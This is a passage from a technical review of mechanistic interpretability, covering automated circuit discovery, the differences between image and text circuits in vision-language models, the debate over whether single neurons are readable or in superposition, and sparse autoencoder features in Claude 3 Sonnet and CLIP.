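Finding this circuit took a long series of experiments chosen by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher supplies prompts, corrupted versions of them, and a threshold. ACDC treats the model as a graph of components and connections, and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much the output probabilities change, usually with KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. If the change is below the threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection, and the connections that remain at the end form the circuit.

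*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits, including the indirect-object circuit. The original paper claims only that ACDC recovers most of a known circuit. ACDC doesn't explain what the parts it keeps do, and it can make the completeness problem worse. If either of two components is enough on its own, deleting the first changes nothing, so the algorithm discards it and keeps only the second.

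Known circuits are also becoming less useful for testing automated methods, because an AI agent that appears to discover one may be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including specific heads, but credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues worked.

ACDC is also slow, because it needs a run of the model for each connection, and even GPT-2 small has around 10,000. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

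effect ≈ (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · gradient of the metric with respect to v's input

According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It returns a score for every connection, and researchers build a circuit from the highest-scoring ones.

The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly, an assumption that *Beyond Patching* (2026) identifies as a known cause of failure. Suppose the metric equals a head's output x up to x = 1 and is flat above that. The clean run has x = 3 and the corrupted run has x = 0. Real patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. At x = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradient is 1 once and 0 four times. The average is 0.2, so the estimate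 is 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6, which is closer to the true value of −1.

Researchers still need to check such estimates against real patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the basic gradient method with real patching in two robot-control models. The two methods agreed closely in one model but not in the other, especially in its early layers.

### The same tasks in text and in images

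VLMs often do worse on a question about a picture than on the same question about a text. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, looked for the reason by comparing the circuits behind the two. They wrote five tasks in matching versions:

- Counting: how many trees are in a list of seven objects, or in a generated picture of them?
- Arithmetic: what is the result of a calculation given as text, or printed in an image?
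- Colour ordering: what colour is the third of four objects in a described or pictured scene?
- Factual recall: in which country is a named or pictured landmark? Other questions concerned athletes and musicians.
- Sentiment: is a described or pictured scene happy, sad or neutral?

Accuracy on text ranged from 25.7% for Pixtral to 99.2% for Qwen, both on arithmetic. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each VLM scored on images than on text.

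| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | −8.4 | +16.8 | −15.9 |
| Arithmetic | −31.6 | −3.0 | −11.5 |
| Colour ordering | −12.6 | +3.2 | −30.1 |
| Factual recall | −5.4 | −38.4 | −14.2 |
| Sentiment | −4.8 | −28.6 | −6.1 |

Images did worse in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The exceptions were Pixtral's results on counting and colour ordering.

The researchers scored every attention head and MLP neuron at each token position, using the gradient method with five points. For each task they kept the smallest set of components with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the model's components and the image circuits 15%.

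They then divided each circuit by position into a part that processes the data (the image or its text equivalent), one that processes the question, and one at the last token that produces the answer. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either, and correcting for chance. Two circuits of 100 components each that share 30 would score 30/170, or 18%, before the correction. The overall average was also 18%.

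Finally, they exchanged matching parts between the two circuits and measured faithfulness again.

| Part of the circuit | Average overlap | Effect of exchanging it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 0% | faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | little |
| Answer | 38% | little |

Different components therefore perform much the same function in processing the question and the answer, and the important difference is in how the model processes the data. This result also makes the overlap figures harder to interpret, because if several sets of components can do the same job, the smallest sufficient set may omit components that both kinds of input use.

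Nikankin and colleagues next compared image tokens with the equivalent text tokens. The two became more similar in later layers, but by then the model had already moved much of the information to the question and answer positions. This suggested that image tokens take on a useful form too late. They tested this with back-patching, in which they ran the model once, saved the image tokens' activations at a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run.

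Back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, but no model gained more than 2.4 on factual recall. The extra processing that back-patching gives the image tokens could help by itself, so the researchers also back-patched the text versions as a control. The gains were smaller in about 79% of cases, but in factual recall the control gained more over half the time for Qwen and Gemma.

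So late alignment seems to explain part of the gap. The 32% may be somewhat too high, since the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each model and task and reported the best.

### Does the explanation hold for other models?

*Too Late to Recall* reports the same timing in LLaVA models but does not support the same remedy. Of the 14 VLMs it tested on facts about things shown in images, 11 did worse than their underlying language models did on text. In three LLaVA models, back-patching recovered 13% of the lost accuracy. Inserting the language model's MLP outputs recovered 16% at random positions and 35% at chosen ones.

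In this study Gemma-3-12B had no deficit, scoring 40% both ways, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found a gap of 14 points. One likely reason is that *Too Late to Recall* counted only questions where the VLM had correctly identified the pictured thing, so part of the gap in the other study may come from failures of recognition. Asking the model to reason in words before answering helped many VLMs, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 28% to 43%. This would make sense if recognition comes late, because once the model has written a name, it can process that name from the first layer.

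In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that image tokens in PaliGemma-3B hardly change between layers, which would mean that back-patching them has little effect. When they copied image activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, the output barely changed (a KL divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 for text). But this would also happen if the last layers no longer relied on the image tokens, so it is weak evidence that the tokens stay the same.

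### Newer circuits in vision-language models

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts black dots. They patched between pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots. Up to layer 15, the count depended on the image tokens. Over layers 15 to 22, it moved to the last token of the prompt, and the question's tokens contributed almost nothing. Of 784 heads, 43 had a clear effect. Some of these attend to the dots and output number words, while later ones attend little to the image and seem to collect information already in the residual stream.

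Che and colleagues patched these heads one at a time and did not trace the connections between them, so their result is more a list of heads than a circuit like the indirect-object one. They say that isolating a complete circuit in such a model is intractable because of the model's size and its backup heads.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, went further by using a simpler task. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside the star. Suppose the star is in panel 4 of one image and panel 2 of another. If patching from the first run into the second makes the model output the letter in panel 4 of the second image, the patch has moved a pointer to a panel and not the letter itself. The researchers found three groups of heads this way:

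- 16 binding heads match the word "star" with the right panel. Patching them moved the pointer in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads.
- 16 relay heads carry the pointer to the position where the answer begins (87.5%).
- 32 gaze heads use the pointer to read the letter from the image (74.0%, compared with 0% for random heads).

They also tested the connections. The patched pointer still took effect in 89.0% of cases when only the relay heads could read it. When they held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model kept its original answer 98.4% of the time.

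If several panels contain stars, the model lists those panels' letters from left to right. The binding heads also link each letter the model has written to that letter's panel, which marks how far the list has progressed. When the researchers blocked attention from the latest comma to the latest letter, the model repeated that letter in 67.8% of cases.

As in GPT-2 small, heads communicate through pointers, and other parts of the model can compensate when a head is blocked. When the gaze heads were prevented from attending to the image, 88.2% of answers remained correct, because tokens between "star" and the answer had also received information about the letter. Blocking that route as well left only 2.6% correct.

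Studies differ on whether image information passes through the question's tokens, apparently because they use different tasks. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* finds that models recognise objects directly from the image tokens, but answer questions about relations between objects through the question's tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used images with unexpected colours, such as a blue banana. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers in any of nine models.

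Studies also broadly agree that text and images share some heads but not the most important ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, looked for heads that find relevant evidence in long documents. Of the 58 heads that ranked highest for text in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also among the highest in the text-only model. Removing the heads found for text and image evidence cut the score on one set of document questions from 48.2% to 5.7%, while removing random heads cut it only to 32.2%. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), the best head for images in Qwen3-VL-8B ranked 118th for text, and the best for text ranked 137th for images, although the two rankings used different measures. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) also finds that the top heads differ between text and images, and that image heads start in deeper layers.

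Some searches find hardly any influential heads. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) patched single heads in the middle layers of three VLMs, where the relevant information was present. Only InternVL3 had a head with a substantial effect. Patching that head changed 13 of 50 answers, and the head attended almost entirely to its own position.

The vision encoder is a larger gap, since these circuits begin after it has processed the image. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) patched every encoder head in several VLMs, using questions about where objects are. No single head restored more than 5% of the right answer's advantage, while patching the encoder's whole output restored 98% to 100%. The encoder's output evidently contains the information, but it is too spread out for a search over single heads to find. *Circuit Tracing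 in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds its circuits from learned features instead of heads.

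## Single neurons: what they respond to and whether they can be read

The circuits of attention heads leave out most of what the neurons in the MLP layers do, although these layers contain most of a typical transformer's weights. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, researchers could label the neurons and read circuits from the weights between them. Early work on image classifiers suggested that many don't, and most researchers came to explain this by superposition, which made labelling such neurons look hopeless. In October 2026, one of the researchers who gathered the early evidence argued that he and his colleagues had misread it.

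### Neurons in InceptionV1

Researchers have two common ways to find out what a neuron in an image classifier responds to. They can collect the photographs that activate it most, or generate an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The second method, feature visualisation, helps when the photographs are ambiguous. If a neuron's top photographs all show skiers, it might detect people, skis or snow, and the generated image may contain only one of these.

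Both methods gave a clear answer for InceptionV1's curve detectors, but neuron 4e:55, in one of the later layers, was more confusing. Olah and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that these didn't share a subtle visual property, because the generated images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

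Other classifiers also have neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50. One was highly active for lipstick and wild boars, the other for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials, but the birds have no obvious connection to them.

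Polysemantic neurons make circuits ambiguous. If 4e:55 has a large positive weight to a neuron in the next layer, that neuron could be detecting cats or cars, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show how such neurons arise. One layer had a dedicated car detector, but the next layer spread its signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saved neurons. Because cars and dogs rarely appear together, the same neurons could carry both signals, and later layers could still tell them apart.

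### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

A neuron can also respond to a meaning shared by inputs that look nothing alike. Neuroscientists have found such cells in people, and *Complete or Sparse* (2026) cites the best-known case, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the medial temporal lobe. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found artificial counterparts in a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. One neuron fired for photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the written word "spider". Others responded to a particular public figure's photograph, caricature and written name.

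CLIP's image encoder receives no text tokens, so it can recognise a name only as a pattern of pixels. It probably learned to do so because captions often repeat words visible in the picture. The neurons' responses were also graded. For example, the one for Donald Trump responded most strongly to Trump and more weakly to close political associates such as Mike Pence.

If a neuron responds to both an object and its written name, writing that name on something else might fool the model. Goh and colleagues tested this on CLIP with a Granny Smith apple. CLIP gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6% for the bare apple. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on it, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. An attacker needs only pen and paper, not access to the model's weights.

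The apple example shows that CLIP reads text and gives it too much weight, but it doesn't show which neurons are responsible. Another attack was a more direct test of one neuron, which the researchers had found to respond to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. When they drew dollar signs over a picture of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

### Neurons that turn image input into words

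CLIP's training on captioned images shaped these neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model trained only on text also has neurons that connect images with words. They connected the language model GPT-J to BEiT, an image encoder trained without captions, through a single linear layer, and trained only that layer, on captioned images. Any neuron in GPT-J that helped translate images into words must therefore have developed during its earlier training on text.

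For each word in a caption, they scored every MLP neuron at every image position:

score = activation × (change in the word's logit per unit of activation)

They then applied the logit lens to each neuron's output weights to see which words it promotes. High-scoring neurons tended to promote words for what was in the picture. Ablating them lowered the probability of the caption word much more than ablating the same number of random neurons did, so these neurons contribute to the caption.

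The linear layer's output vectors did not decode to words describing the image, so Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation happens inside GPT-J. But results from the newer lenses in other VLMs suggest that these neurons may partly convert a concept already present into the format of output words.

### The argument from superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out when a network would gain from letting features overlap. Their toy network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it into a vector h with fewer dimensions, and tries to reconstruct the list:

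h = W · x

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂.

A network can represent three features, A, B and C, in only two dimensions by pointing their directions 120° apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, b is zero. If only A is present, with a value of 1, then h = (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. If A and B are both present with a value of 1, then h = (0.5, 0.87) and the output is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first two values should be 1, so the squared error is 0.5. If all three are present with a value of 1, they cancel out, so the output is all zeros and the squared error is 3.

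Alternatively, the network can give A and B a dimension each and ignore C. It then makes an error of 1 whenever C is present and none otherwise. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the features occur. If each is present independently with the same probability, the average errors are:

| Probability that a feature is present | Three overlapping directions | Two separate directions, C ignored |
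|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.0165 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Overlap works much better for rare features because they are seldom active at the same time. When features were frequent, the trained toy networks stored only as many as they had dimensions and dropped the rest. They stored more when features were rare, for example by arranging five features in two dimensions as a pentagon.

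The example also shows why this would make neurons hard to read. The first coordinate of h is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The network could have assigned the directions in many equally good ways, so the shared value is not evidence that B and C have anything in common. A large network has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and most properties of text or images are rare. If neurons store features like this, labelling neurons one at a time won't work, and researchers have to search for the underlying directions instead. This argument led much of the field to learned dictionaries, mainly sparse autoencoders. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gave superposition as a reason neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

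However, polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. For example, a network with two neurons could store two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the network has room for both features, but each neuron still responds to both.

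### Whether the early evidence was misread

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected superposition as an explanation for InceptionV1's confusing neurons. Cammarata, who had helped write *Zoom In* and the study of CLIP, now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the claim that networks are readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

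Cammarata reinterprets both classic examples. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report, says he now describes neuron 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the old visualisation method added whiskers and fur to its images. The newer method generates images that activate the network much as real photographs do, and his team also checked what suppresses a neuron.

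The second example is the car signal spread over dog neurons. Cammarata says he and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and that he has seen no other like it. He also says that no later neuron reads the combination, although the superposition account requires one to. Leiphone reports that, in the new interpretation, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which would include a car seen from the front.

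Cammarata's more general evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. He attributes this to faults in the architecture that hampered learning in the deep layers. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. The networks remained readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, a neuron covered a broader category, such as cars in general rather than one kind of car.

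He also tried to force superposition. According to Leiphone, he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were readable but responded more broadly than before. One responded to curves and rings and replaced about ten detectors for separate angles. This is a weaker test than it may seem, because the toy model predicts overlap only for rare features, and curves are common in photographs. A layer that has to store thousands of rare objects would be a harder test.

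Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out to related ones during training. In one language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last patterns look unrelated without the middle one. But people can connect almost any two things through enough intermediate steps, so a plausible chain isn't good evidence unless researchers can watch the neuron branch out during training. Cammarata says he has done this with retrained versions of the original InceptionV1. Even then, a neuron with several related meanings can leave a circuit ambiguous, since a later neuron may use only one of them.

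Other work supports the idea that a network's design affects how readable its neurons are. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary model of the same width and 50% by chance. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an early image classifier, and that directions from a standard statistical method are easier to interpret and more complete. This fits Cammarata's view of older architectures.

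Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also makes a theoretical argument for a compromise. She expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is much greater, but not in the neurons. She thinks overlap in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The toy model is compatible with this because its compressed vector has no activation function, which makes it more like a residual stream than a layer of neurons. *Complete or Sparse* proves that under certain conditions the best code gives each underlying variable its own neuron. One of its assumptions, that activations can't be negative, doesn't hold for the neurons in many current language models.

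### Measurements on language models

Those models use gated neurons. From the vector x that enters the MLP layer, a gated neuron computes two dot products and multiplies them, after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is close to zero when g · x is strongly negative, so the neuron's activation a is then nearly zero whatever the second factor is. The neuron adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. Because a can be positive or negative, the neuron can push in two opposite directions. Cammarata calls these its poles and counts them separately.

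Results from 2023 were discouraging. Cammarata recounts that Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing.

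*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, reports more precise measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. For each neuron they studied, they also traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped its firings by role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others in its effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second role for tornadoes.

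AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This test is fairly easy, since the description "mentions Colorado" would do well even if the neuron also fired for Utah. A harder test replaced the neuron's activations with token-by-token predictions. Where the neuron fires strongly, this recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

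Researchers outside Goodfire have reached partly similar conclusions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, using the Jacobian lens to interpret the output vectors. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). In both cases it adds the word "John", which an automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention.

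In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron that fires on many unrelated inputs can still pass the test if it contributes one concept at a time. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

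*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), also from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to stand in for an MLP layer. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations alone. They were clearly less interpretable when judged by examples from their whole activation range, because a neuron's weaker activations form several separate clusters.

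Single neurons also fail to detect some narrow patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 examples. The selected transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. But in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, neurons did so in 20.1% of cases. If a model recognises a phrase through a combination of neurons, labelling each neuron separately won't reveal this.

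### How many neurons a prediction needs

These studies mostly agree that a neuron's strong activations are easier to interpret than its weak ones, so a model should be easier to interpret if it can do without more of the weak ones. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) objects that Goodfire measured how many activations can be dropped in only one model. The group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLPs. The group kept only the strongest activations for each token and measured how many a model needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

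In the dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
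| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also rechecked Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but had left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. If this is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. A more efficient selection, which ranks all of them together, needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group has not yet made this comparison for Goodfire's model.

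Individual neurons could still be readable despite these numbers, since a model could use 286,000 neurons for a token and each could have a clear meaning. But with so many neurons, it is harder to explain a whole prediction in terms of them. inneratom-ai has yet to publish a planned test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

Narrower questions need far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Another Goodfire study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), searched for such groups without choosing the behaviours in advance. The researchers recorded which neurons most influenced Llama-3.1-8B's next word on ten million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together unusually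 often, and divided the resulting graph into groups of up to 128 neurons.

After the word "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel. The researchers removed all six on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", and the predictions changed substantially, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. They then kept these six, along with four that are active on most kinds of text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, apparently because the others compensate.

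Over another ten million prompts, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases. The share fell to 8.7% when they required explanations for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. They attribute the unexplained cases partly to the limits of their search and partly to computations that may not depend on small groups of neurons.

The choice of text could also affect all these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable for explaining unexpected behaviour, and proposes testing Goodfire's descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description based on ordinary text may not predict what a neuron does on these inputs.

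## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into features

The residual stream has no neurons to label, so researchers must find its features another way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hoped that these directions would be the features the model uses. Much of the field worked intensively on SAEs from 2023 on, with mixed results.

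### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream at one layer, and record its activations on many inputs. They then train the SAE on these recordings without changing the model. For an activation x, the encoder computes how strongly each feature i is present, and the decoder adds up the features' directions:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + Σ f_i · d_i

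The vector e_i detects feature i, d_i is the feature's direction, and b_i and c are constants. Training adjusts all four to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i · ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, which keeps most features at zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Without the length ‖d_i‖, training could lower the penalty without setting more features to zero, by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

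For example, a sparse autoencoder could use the three directions from the toy model of superposition, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), in both its encoder and decoder, with the constants set to zero. For the activation x = (2, 0), only A is active, with a value of 2. The decoder returns 2 · A = (2, 0), which equals x.

With λ = 0.4, the loss is 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If the encoder instead gave A an activation of 1.8, the error would be 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty 0.72, for a lower total of 0.76. L1 training therefore makes SAEs underestimate how strongly features are present, an effect called shrinkage.

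TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero, so they don't need the penalty. With k = 1, A keeps its full value of 2. The drawback is that a simple input gets as many features as a complicated one. A variant called BatchTopK sets only the average number of features per input across a batch, so individual inputs can use more or fewer.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

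Early SAEs produced readable features from small language models, but it was unclear whether the method would work on large ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on text activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

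Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Chinese, Russian and Greek. For four features with simple meanings, Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 passages per feature fitted the proposed name. Passages with strong activations fitted well, while weaker activations often came from related things, such as other landmarks in San Francisco. These ratings don't test whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present, which the researchers found harder to measure.

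A feature's name can also be too broad or too narrow, so the researchers tested alternatives. One feature fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on the same bug in two other programming languages but not on the same typo in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. Because it fired on division by zero and other invalid operations too, the researchers concluded that it represents errors in code.

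"Scaling Monosemanticity" used steering to test whether features affect the model's output. The experiments split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, fixed one feature at a chosen value, and added the error back. Setting the code-error feature to three times its usual maximum made the model report an error in a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, the model ignored a real bug and predicted what the program would have printed without the bug. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge. These values are outside the normal range, so the experiments show how a feature can change the output, but not how much it contributes in ordinary use.

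A feature's activation is a poor guide to how much the feature contributes to the model's output. Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature on two prompts and found that the effect of ablation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the feature's activation, compared with 0.81 for a gradient-based estimate of the effect.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model.

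### Text features that respond to images

The bridge feature fired on photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, and other features also fired on pictures that matched their names, although the training data for these SAEs contained no images. The SAEs can't have learned this match from their training data, so pictures of the bridge and sentences about it must move Claude's middle-layer activations in a common direction. This is good evidence that the model represents some concepts in a shared way across text and images.

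The result is much weaker evidence about how many concepts text and images share. Templeton and colleagues picked the example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, rather than sampling them at random, so the examples don't show how often features fire on the wrong pictures or miss the right ones. Training on text also limits the dictionary to text features, some of which may also respond to images. If Claude uses a direction only for pictures, such as one for a texture or a position in the frame, nothing in the text training would lead the SAE to learn it.

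The published steering experiments used text prompts, so they don't show whether Claude uses the bridge feature when it answers a question about a photograph. That would need a separate test, because how strongly a feature activates correlates only weakly with its effect.

### Vision encoders

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained L1 and TopK SAEs on every layer of a CLIP image encoder, expanding activations of 768 numbers into 49,152 features. In the L1 SAEs, a single image patch activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 per token in SAEs trained on GPT-2. They interpreted this gap as a fundamental difference between vision and language. But the number of active features also depends on how heavily training penalises them, so comparing separately trained SAEs can't establish whether that interpretation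 is correct.

One study measured steerability by fixing one feature at a high value in every image patch and recording how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Of 12,000 features tested in the last layer, 1,322 had a concentrated effect, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one concept, such as "dragon". In a sample of a quarter of the units, features could steer CLIP toward about 550 of the words and neurons toward about 50. Similar proportions of features and neurons were steerable, so features reached more words because the SAE has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons.

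The researchers then removed unwanted features to correct known errors. CLIP classifies a person's gender partly by whether their hair is blond. Removing the blond-hair features raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1%. For birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, the gain was smaller, from 22.4% to 24.6%.

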